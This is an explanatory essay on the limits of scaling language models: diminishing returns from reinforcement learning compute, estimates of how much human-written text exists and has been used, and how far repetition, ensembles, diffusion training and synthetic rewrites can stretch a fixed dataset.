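Reinforcement learning has diminishing returns of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring them, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

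R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times, so further doublings add very little.

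The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run, and it closely matched the results of the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the model and how it was trained. In one setup, doing the last step of the calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

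Each curve holds for one model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 problems, kept 1,000 of them for testing and trained on the rest repeatedly. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. They didn't test whether a larger or more varied set would raise it further, so the apparent limit on what more compute can achieve could partly reflect a shortage of good problems. Their results also leave open whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out ones the model already had.

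Most developers may never reach the point where performance plateaus. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute available to most training runs. Over the range tested, a simpler law fits about as well, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. This can't continue forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, and even before then each equal gain takes twice as much additional compute as the last.

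Companies have also used up much of their room to increase reinforcement learning compute without greatly increasing their total training budgets. Ord estimated in February 2026 that they could increase it about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Once the two match, tripling reinforcement learning compute means roughly doubling the whole training budget. Mainly for this reason, he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

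### Progress per year and progress per unit

The rising index is compatible with Ord's pessimism about returns, because the index shows progress per year, while returns are progress per unit of input. Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew about fourfold each year. Suppose a company does this for three years and its models improve by 14 index points each year. Starting from one unit of compute, it adds 3 units in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third. It gets 4.7 points per added unit in the first year and 0.3 in the third. Its progress is a straight line on a chart, even though each point in the third year took 16 times as much added compute as in the first.

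The decline is much smaller by METR's measure. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold, task length per unit of compute falls by about 18% a year. With METR's recent estimates of faster growth, it might not fall at all. This doesn't settle whether longer tasks are worth the money. Ben West, who took part in the discussion with Ord, points out that on a simple view a task twice as long is worth twice as much, because people are paid by the hour. Doubling the horizon would then justify at most doubling the compute. West thinks this view is probably too simple, and there is little evidence on how a model's value changes with its ability.

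The answer also depends on which inputs one counts. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, so returns on the compute used in final training runs may have improved. But final runs are a small part of what developers spend. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

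### Why the trends can't isolate data

None of these series shows how much of the improvement came from data. Within a few months in 2024, developers increased reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute for each answer. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes from one another or from those of newly bought or better-filtered training data. Some gains don't come from training at all. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once projected that increasing a training budget from $10 million to $100 million would raise the share of a model's programs that work from about 65% to 75%, and that even a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. The record already exceeded its projections for budgets 10 and 100 times larger, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

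OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but it did not necessarily use less text. A smaller model can be trained on more text and still require less compute.

Controlled experiments would give better evidence, but of those described here, Sinha and colleagues varied model size, and Khatri and colleagues increased compute on a fixed set of problems. To measure what data contributes, researchers would have to train the same model on, say, one, ten and a hundred units of text and compare how long a task each version can complete. If ten times the text made the tasks only 2.3 times as long, step errors would be falling about as slowly as the data term. A much larger increase in task length would mean that loss understates the benefit of the extra text.

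## How much recorded human knowledge is there, and how much has been used?

Developers can train a model on ten times as much text only if that text exists and they can get it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much there is, and was revised in 2024. Epoch AI, which published the work, puts the revised estimate at about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by humans, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

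### Counting the public web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the team estimated the number of pages from word frequencies. Suppose a word appears on one in a thousand pages in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it. If the sample is typical, Google must index about 250 billion pages. The team repeated this with 100 words, from common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At about 2,000 tokens a page, 250 billion pages hold roughly 510 trillion tokens.

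Much of this text is poor training material, such as duplicated pages, lists of links and advertising. The team assumed that between 10% and 40% would remain after filtering, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. They then allowed for training on the same text several times, which multiplies the effective stock by 2 to 5. Combining the low ends of both adjustments gives about 100 trillion tokens, and combining the high ends gives about 1,000 trillion, which matches the published interval.

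Much of the headline figure is therefore repeated text. If filtering leaves a fifth of the web's text, there are only about 100 trillion tokens of unique text to train on.

The count may also miss writing in languages other than English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate of around 20% for the whole web. If the lower figure is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as they thought.

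### When the text might run out

The 2022 version of the study predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half from scraped web pages and the rest from sources such as books, scientific papers, news and code. Epoch AI later moved the date because of two findings by other researchers. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections, which made the estimated stock five times larger. The second was that models could train on the same text several times without much loss of benefit, which increased the effective stock by a further factor of 2 to 5.

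The 2022 study was right about demand for training data but underrated ordinary web pages as a source of it. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the stock of high-quality text as the study had defined it.

The revised forecast gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The date depends partly on how developers divide their computing power between parameters and text. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, which Epoch expected developers to reach in 2028. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so companies often train them on far more text than this ratio recommends. At five times the recommended ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

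In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reported that language model datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year. The accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says there is enough public text to keep scaling "to at least 2027", but the full report says developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. Both refer to the same stock, so they differ mostly on how fast developers will use it.

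Exponential growth also explains why the range of dates is so narrow even though the size of the stock is so uncertain. If datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, a stock ten times larger would last only about 2.3 years longer, and a web 2.25 times larger would last about ten months longer.

### What developers say they have used

According to The Decoder, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its two V4 models, released in 2026, on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek itself says "more than 32T" for both. The year before, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 30 trillion, according to *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a policy proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

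The larger DeepSeek dataset is about a ninth of Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, or a third of the distinct text on the web if the web has 100 trillion tokens of it. The true share of the web is probably lower, because some of DeepSeek's text comes from elsewhere. DeepSeek lists licensed material as well as public data, but The Decoder notes that the company doesn't name the datasets or the licensors.

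These disclosures suggest slower growth than Epoch's trend. From Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to DeepSeek's 33 trillion in 2026, datasets grew about 1.5-fold a year. Starting from 33 trillion in mid-2026, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028 at Epoch's rate of 2.7-fold a year, but not until about the end of 2031 at 1.5-fold. However, three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the companies with the strongest models may be training on much more data.

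OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of their training sets. The Institute for Progress doubts that they are hiding datasets 10 or 100 times larger, because training on them would take proportionally more computing power, and these companies seem to use about as many chips as one would expect. This is reasonable evidence against a hundredfold difference but weaker evidence against a threefold one, because a smaller model can train on more text with the same computing power.

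A model can also be trained on a text without retaining the facts in it. DeepSeek trained two models on almost the same amount of text, one with 1.6 trillion parameters and the other with 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, finds that the larger model does significantly better on tests of factual knowledge and attributes the difference to the larger model's greater capacity to retain knowledge. A bigger model can therefore still gain some knowledge from text that developers have already used.

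The unused public text may not improve prediction much. Under the refitted scaling law, increasing the training data from 33 trillion to 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by only about 0.013, even if repeated text were as useful as new text.

### Papers, books and clinical records

The scientific literature is surprisingly small. Villalobos and colleagues started from an estimate that the web held 114 million scientific articles in English in 2014, and assumed that the total had grown by half by 2022, to about 170 million. If growth continued at their rate of 4.5% a year, there are now about 200 million. At 6,000 words each, these articles contain 1.2 trillion words, or 1.6 trillion tokens.

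English-language papers contain about 0.3% as much text as the indexed web and about 5% as much as the larger DeepSeek dataset. A developer who had all of them would therefore have to repeat them for papers to make up a tenth of a dataset that size. Papers made up 10–20% of several early high-quality datasets, but those datasets were much smaller.

For books, the same study estimated 620 billion to 1.8 trillion words in digital form, or about 0.8 to 2.4 trillion tokens. Most books exist only on paper. To estimate the total number of books, the study took a figure of 2.6 million new books a year and assumed that this number had always grown by 4% annually. Dividing 2.6 million by the natural logarithm of 1.04 gives about 66 million books. At 100,000 words each, that is about 9 trillion tokens. Because the publishing figure seemed unreliable, the study also cited others between 500,000 and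 4 million a year, which would put the total between 2 and 14 trillion tokens.

| Body of text | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| Indexed web, unfiltered | 510 trillion |
| Indexed web, after filtering | 51–204 trillion |
| Training text of the larger DeepSeek V4 model | 33 trillion |
| All books ever published | 9 trillion |
| Digital books | 0.8–2.4 trillion |
| Scientific papers in English | 1.6 trillion |

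Scanning every book in the world would add only about a quarter to a dataset the size of DeepSeek's. Books and papers may be worth much more per token than web pages, but there aren't enough of them to sustain 2.7-fold growth for even one more year.

Clinical records are harder to count because they are scattered across hospitals and no search engine indexes them. The Institute for Progress includes them in its list of valuable private data but doesn't estimate their size. If a billion patients each had 10,000 words of notes, the total would be 13 trillion tokens, eight times the scientific literature. The real number could easily be several times higher or lower. Doctors often copy earlier notes into new ones, so much of the text would be repetition. Word counts also leave out scans and most of the information in a long series of blood tests.

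### Text that developers cannot easily get

Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away, or block them outright. Developers keep the copies they already have, so a block mainly cuts them off from new writing, such as this year's news and research. It also favours companies that copied the web early.

Copyright makes some text expensive to use, but not entirely unavailable. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use under American law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A company that buys and scans books is therefore in a much stronger legal position, at least in that court.

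Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because it applies to the largest stores of unused text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 760 trillion tokens. They estimated the text on four platforms and divided each figure by that platform's share of web traffic. The four results ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion, so the average is accurate only to within a factor of ten. They also estimate that instant messages hold over 1,000 trillion tokens. This figure is about a third too low because they converted words to tokens the wrong way round, but the other uncertainties are much larger.

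Text on platforms and in messages, plus a generous estimate for the indexed web, comes to about 3,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt anyone will be able to use it all, because doing so would gravely violate users' privacy and because competing companies control different parts of it. Most of the text is chat, which is probably less useful for training than ordinary web pages.

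Clinical records are more likely to be worth the trouble, but they are also among the most sensitive records people have. Hospitals generally need consent or another legal basis to share them, unless they first remove the details that identify patients. Removing names may not be enough if a patient has a rare disease and the notes give dates and places.

Access is also very uneven between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. If the same percentage applied to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web, there would be 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, and perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion after filtering. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which don't share their data with outside developers. China's National Data Administration plans to build national training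 datasets by 2028 for fields including healthcare, energy and manufacturing.

A Chinese model can make up for some of the shortage of Chinese text by learning from text in other languages. Chemistry is the same in every language, so a model can learn much of it from English papers. The shortage matters more for knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as local medical practice or how to run a particular kind of factory.

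Private archives are similarly important for science. A drug company's files may describe thousands of compounds that failed and never appeared in a journal. The company would have to agree to share these records, and it may see them as an advantage over its competitors. A better crawler or a larger budget for web data would not supply them.

### Is there a million times more data?

In a paper, the Institute for Progress argues that there is no real shortage of data for AI, only a problem of access. It compares training sets of a few hundred terabytes with the 180 to 200 zettabytes of data digitised worldwide. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the ratio is closer to a billion than a million. The "million" in the paper's title would still hold if 99.9% of the data were useless.

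But very little of it is text. At the essay's rate of 6 terabytes per trillion tokens, the 3,000 trillion tokens on the web, closed platforms and messaging services would take up 18,000 terabytes, or one ten-millionth of 180 zettabytes. Even unfiltered, that is only about 90 times the size of the larger DeepSeek dataset. In the 2022 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues guessed that a worldwide effort to record all text messages, phone calls and video meetings might produce 10^16 words. Even that would be only about 400 times DeepSeek's training text.

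A million times more data would therefore have to come mostly from video, sensors and other machine-made records, and bytes are a poor measure of how much a model can learn from these. Epoch AI counts one second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens of text, or 180 bytes. A second of ordinary high-definition video takes up roughly 600,000 bytes, over 3,000 times as much. Worldwide totals also count every stored copy of the same file, such as a popular film, and they don't show how much of the data is video, text or anything else.

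Much of the rest is predictable, so a model would learn little from it. A factory thermometer that records the temperature every second produces over 31 million readings a year, but a model could soon predict most of them from the previous reading. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that data from astronomy and genomics would come to about 10^18 tokens if all of it were counted, but much of it is noise or repetition. Two people's genomes, for example, are almost identical.

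The Institute for Progress argues that private data is unusually good because organisations depend on it and keep checking it. That is a reason to trust a bank's card payment records, but accurate data can still be uninformative, since another billion card payments would teach a model little about anything else.

The essay's case is stronger for health records and unpublished research, which could fill gaps in coverage. It proposes that owners keep control over which of an AI system's answers draw on their data, and that they earn money each time the data is useful. This might persuade some hospitals and companies to share. The amounts would be tiny by the essay's own measure, since the 13 trillion tokens of clinical notes in the earlier illustration would take up about 80 terabytes, less than a billionth of the world's data.

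## How far can a fixed body of text be stretched?

The easiest way to get more training out of a limited supply of text is to train on it more than once. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already assumes that developers will do this, and that it will multiply the effective supply by two to five.

The usual formula for the value of repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They assumed that each pass over the same text adds a little less than the pass before it, always in the same proportion. The total is then

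D_eff = U × (1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. D_eff is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect, and it replaces D in the scaling law.

Their value for R\* was about 15, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. For four passes, R is 3 and e^(−3/15) is 0.819, so the repeats add 15 × (1 − 0.819), or about 2.7 copies. Including the first pass, the total is about 3.7 copies.

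| Passes | Equivalent copies of fresh text | Data term compared with one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 62% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 42% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 | 36% |

The last column uses the refitted data exponent of 0.3658. Eight passes halve the data term, but even unlimited passes would not reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

### When repetition does harm

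When text is repeated often enough, a large enough model starts to memorise it, including quirks that don't help it predict anything else. This is called overfitting, and it makes the loss rise. Muennighoff's formula doesn't account for this, so its predicted loss never rises, however often the text repeats.

Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and added a penalty for overfitting to the scaling law. The simplest version is

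L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but each extra pass adds a penalty of P × N/U. This penalty grows with the number of parameters the model has per distinct token.

A fuller version, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of passes, fits better. With that version's fitted constants, for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, going from one pass to eight lowers the data term by about 0.83 and adds a penalty of about 0.13, so the model improves. Going from eight to 16 lowers the data term by another 0.15 but adds about 0.34 to the penalty, so the model gets worse. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the penalty by about 2.5.

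A formula can fit old results well and still lead to poor training choices, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested those choices. For a given amount of text and compute, they used three different laws to calculate the best model size and number of passes over the text, then trained a model for each law. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

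| Distinct tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff's law | Law with overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10^18 operations | 280M parameters, 12 passes: 25.3 | 500M, 7 passes: 23.9 | 700M, 5 passes: 22.9 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10^19 operations | 390M, 8 passes: 19.0 | 550M, 6 passes: 18.7 | 700M, 5 passes: 18.5 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10^19 operations | 700M, 10 passes: 20.4 | 950M, 7 passes: 19.3 | 2.2B, 3 passes: 17.7 |

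The new law outperformed both older laws each time. A developer who followed either older law and doubled the compute on 500 million tokens would have ended up with a worse model.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept Muennighoff's formula but let R\* vary. In their models, which had 14 million to 600 million parameters, R\* fell as models grew and as the amount of text per parameter rose. With 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R\* of about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model, so unlimited repetition would be worth about five copies rather than 16. The same fit gives only about 1.6 copies for a 70-billion-parameter model, but such a model is more than a hundred times larger than any they trained, so this estimate is very uncertain. Still, if the trend is even roughly right, Epoch's multiplier of two to five is too generous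 for large models.

Repetition is less harmful when only part of the text repeats. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of text from one subject or language with a practically unlimited supply of fresh general text. In one set of runs, the scarce text was 50 million tokens of German and the rest was English. Across more than 2,000 runs, the best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. The fresh text kept the model learning things that generalise, which delayed memorisation.

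Fifteen passes over the 1.6 trillion tokens of English-language scientific papers would come to 24 trillion tokens, enough to make up a large part of a modern training set. However, the largest model in these experiments had 805 million parameters, and the best number of passes fell as models grew.

### Using more compute on the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually raised the loss. They also point out that Muennighoff's team removed most of the runs with this rise in loss before fitting its formula.

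The first remedy was weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Training keeps restoring the parameters that encode patterns found in many documents, while the quirks of a single document tend to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. The best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times as high, and with this change the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

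The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the researchers averaged. The models had the same design and were trained on the same text, but differed in the order of the text and their random starting values. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

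| Method | Lowest loss | Data saved compared with standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, tuned | 3.75 | none |
| High weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensembles of unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. With models the team actually trained, the savings were 2.09 times for a single model and 3.75 times for an ensemble of five, each with 1.4 billion parameters.

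Even those savings take a lot of compute. Five such models together have 7 billion parameters, or 35 for every token of text, which is 700 times Chinchilla's ratio. If each member made about 16 passes, the ensemble took roughly 11,000 times the training compute implied by Chinchilla's ratio for the same text. Nobody could do this with 33 trillion tokens, since the ensemble would need over a quadrillion parameters. It is much more realistic with a small and valuable dataset, such as the records of one hospital. The finished model needn't be large. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

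They also tried a more practical case, in which a model that already has general training is trained further on one subject. They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text from a collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the whole collection averaged 39.2%, so Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold data saving.

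That number probably overstates the method's benefit. The model trained on all 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier paper, and training in smaller batches raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The same change might well have helped with 73 billion. High weight decay, which made a large difference in the first experiment, didn't help here at all.

It is also unclear whether the savings grow or shrink with more text. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the loss fell at nearly the same rate under all three methods, which suggests that the better methods save a fixed multiple of data at any scale. Qin and colleagues, however, would expect the benefit of reusing text to shrink as models and datasets grow together. If the saving stayed at 5.17 times, it would cover about 20 months of growth in training sets at Epoch's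 rate of 2.7-fold a year.

### Hiding part of the text

A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. Training hides different tokens on each pass over the text, so the model gets a different task each time and should take longer to overfit.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that for the same compute and a single pass, diffusion models do best with two to five times as much text as ordinary ones. But diffusion models tolerate far more repetition. According to the fitted law, one with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. This figure is an extrapolation, and it only estimates when further passes start to do harm, so the last several hundred before that point might add almost nothing.

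Later work has made the advantage look much smaller. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model. With high weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The reported loss of a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, so the last two results are too close to show which model is better. Most of the earlier advantage seems to have come from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that had too little protection against overfitting.

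Hiding tokens still helps a little on top of high weight decay. Xu and colleagues had ordinary models predict the next token twice, once from the full text and once with some earlier tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

Under the Chinchilla law, extra text should lower the loss by the same amount for a small model and a large one. In these runs, the larger models gained more. The team therefore proposed a law that, like the one in *Skaling*, lets model size and data interact:

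L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply a model goes from being limited by its size to being limited by its data. For a model of unlimited size, the loss above the floor falls as U^(−α/(1+α)), as the theory of discrete skills predicts. This is some evidence for the theory, whose predictions matched the refitted Chinchilla constants poorly. When the team fitted both laws to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict runs with 400 million, the new law's typical error was 0.006 and Chinchilla's was 0.031.

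Extrapolating the new law much further would be risky. Its fitted floor is 0.306, compared with 1.82 for the refitted Chinchilla law. The test texts differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Experiments with a few hundred million tokens can't show what happens with unlimited text. The estimate of 1.3 times also depends on this curve.

### Rewriting the same documents

Developers can also have a model reword existing text instead of repeating it verbatim. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens from 164,000 web documents and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one as an encyclopedia article, up to 32 times. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of originals and rewrites. Its loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, about the same improvement as from training on 1.48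 times as many original documents. There seemed to be little more to gain from going beyond 32 versions.

The arrangement of the rewritten text mattered too. The saving rose to 1.64 times when the researchers joined all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end. It rose to 1.80 times when they instead cut each document into pieces and had Llama explain how each piece led to the next.

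These savings count only the 200 million tokens available to the small model. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 75,000 times as many, and its rewrites may contain some of what it learned from them. This is a particular concern with the explanations, because Llama may have added information about the subject that wasn't in the document. Kim and colleagues accept this concern but give reasons to think that Llama's extra knowledge doesn't account for all of the benefit. The rewrites helped more when they trained a student model five times larger, whereas a student that was only copying a better model should gain less as it catches up. They also cite an experiment in which training the same Llama model on its own rewrites improved its recall of facts.

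Qin and colleagues found that, at 20 tokens per parameter, rewrites worked better than simple repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters and worse for models with more than about 190 million. Their fitted law suggests that rewrites become ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more and plenty of text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the megadoc result, because the model in that experiment had less than one token per parameter, and Qin and colleagues also found that rewrites do best when text is that scarce. But text is usually not that scarce for a frontier developer with tens of trillions of tokens.

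### Model collapse

If models learn from text that other models wrote, mistakes could build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this danger in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). When each model learns only from the output of the one before it, rare cases disappear first, and the output eventually bears little resemblance to the original data.

To see why, suppose someone takes 100 measurements, calculates their average and variance (a measure of how spread out they are), and draws 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that average and variance. They then repeat the process using only the new numbers. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so the calculated variance is on average a fraction 1/n too small, where n is the sample size. After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k of the original. With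 100 numbers a round, it falls by half after 69 rounds.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the variance right on average across many repetitions of the whole experiment, but only because a few repetitions end up with a very large variance. In a typical repetition, the variance still shrinks towards zero.

Facts can be lost more suddenly. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model that has learned it perfectly generates a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on the new model's output. Specialised medical knowledge would therefore be among the first to be lost, because it appears so rarely.

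The usual reply is that the original data can be kept. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. The same thing happens with the bell curve. If every round keeps all earlier numbers and adds n new ones, round k loses 1/(n × k²) of the variance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, so with 100 new numbers per round, the total expected loss stays below 1.7% however long the process continues.

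Experiments with language models are consistent with this, at least over a single round. Kim and colleagues (2025) had a 300-million-parameter model write text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model was clearly better than the first.

Collapse is therefore more a problem of careless data handling than an inevitable result of using generated text. It is still a practical problem on the public web, where pages aren't reliably labeled as written by a person or a model. Developers have copies of the web from before language models were common, but those copies contain no later discoveries.

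### More computation, but no new observations

A model can learn from text that it or a similar model has written, even though a theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, appears to rule this out. The theorem implies that new text produced from existing data alone can't contain more information about the world than the data did.

But the theorem describes what a perfect reader could extract with unlimited time. Real models miss a great deal on a first reading, and generated text can make what they missed easier to learn. Suppose that, according to a report, 20 of 100 patients died on an old drug and 10 of 100 on a new one. A model can write a passage working out that, on these figures, doctors would have to treat ten patients with the new drug to prevent one death. This may not appear in the report, but it follows from the numbers, so the passage adds computation rather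 than new information.

Rewriting a trial report doesn't add observations. Suppose a drug trial with 100 patients in each group finds a benefit of 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5. The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points, and having a model rewrite the report 32 times wouldn't narrow that range. Anyone who mistook the 32 versions for independent trials would calculate a standard error of 0.9 and be far too confident. Learning more about the drug's effect requires results from more patients.

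The megadoc experiments suggest that much of the benefit of generated text comes from extra computation. With megadocs, the small model could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When the researchers trained it with the settings that were best for ordinary rewrites, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of versions. Putting the original document last also worked better than putting it first. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because reconstructing a detailed document from looser versions is harder than summarising it, and so teaches the model more.

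Generated text can contain new observations if it draws on information from outside the original text. Llama's rewrites, for example, could include facts from Llama's own training data. Testing a model's guess in a laboratory also produces a new observation, but checking a proof with a program adds only more computation.

This limit matters little in mathematics, where proofs need no observations. In medicine, computation can reveal what existing trials imply together, but not how a drug affects people without relevant data.

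### How much less data people need

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by adolescence, or about 130 million tokens. The larger DeepSeek V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 250,000 times as many.

Since 2023, the BabyLM competitions have challenged researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the best entries did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many of those tests were about grammar. Many teams tried arranging the text from easy to hard, but this mostly failed. The winning entry in 2024 combined predicting the next word with filling in hidden ones, much as Xu and colleagues did later. Entries that year tended to score better if they used more compute.

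100 million words contain enough examples to learn most of English grammar, but models learn much less from the content than people do. Xu and colleagues tested their best 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 million tokens, on RACE, which consists of reading questions from English exams for Chinese secondary-school pupils. It got 27.7% right, when guessing would give 25%. A native English-speaking teenager who had heard or read a similar number of words would find most of the questions easy.

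The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. Like the comparison with learner drivers, it leaves out what children have seen and done. Children can also ask questions, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. Vision can't be the whole explanation, though, since children born blind also learn to speak and reason. The factor of 250,000 also partly reflects different goals. No teenager knows as much chemistry, law and Portuguese as a large language model, and a model that only had to match a teenager would need far fewer than 33 trillion tokens.

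Even so, the measured gains are small compared with this gap. If the 5.17-fold saving from weight decay and ensembles, the 1.80-fold saving from megadocs and the 1.3-fold saving from hidden tokens could be multiplied together, the total would be about 12-fold. The model would still use about 20,000 times as much text as a teenager. Nobody has shown that the savings combine this way, and the first figure assumes infinite compute.

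## Can better data replace more data?

Reusing text somewhat reduces the need to collect new text, and choosing better text might reduce it more. To compare the quality of two collections, researchers train the same model on the same number of tokens from each and see which gives the lower loss or the higher test scores.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), from Apple, examines filters that keep web pages resembling a small set of documents regarded as high quality. Models trained on the filtered pages did better on tests but did not necessarily get better at predicting those documents. The filtered pages could even be better training material than the documents they were chosen to resemble. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, concludes that the best data selection varies with the task and the computing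 budget.

### How a quality filter works

In a typical filter, a small program called a classifier scores every document, and the developer keeps those above a threshold. In 2024, Guilherme Penedo and colleagues built the FineWeb-Edu dataset this way. They had a language model rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and trained a classifier to imitate its ratings. They used the classifier to score 15 trillion tokens of web text and dropped every page below 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

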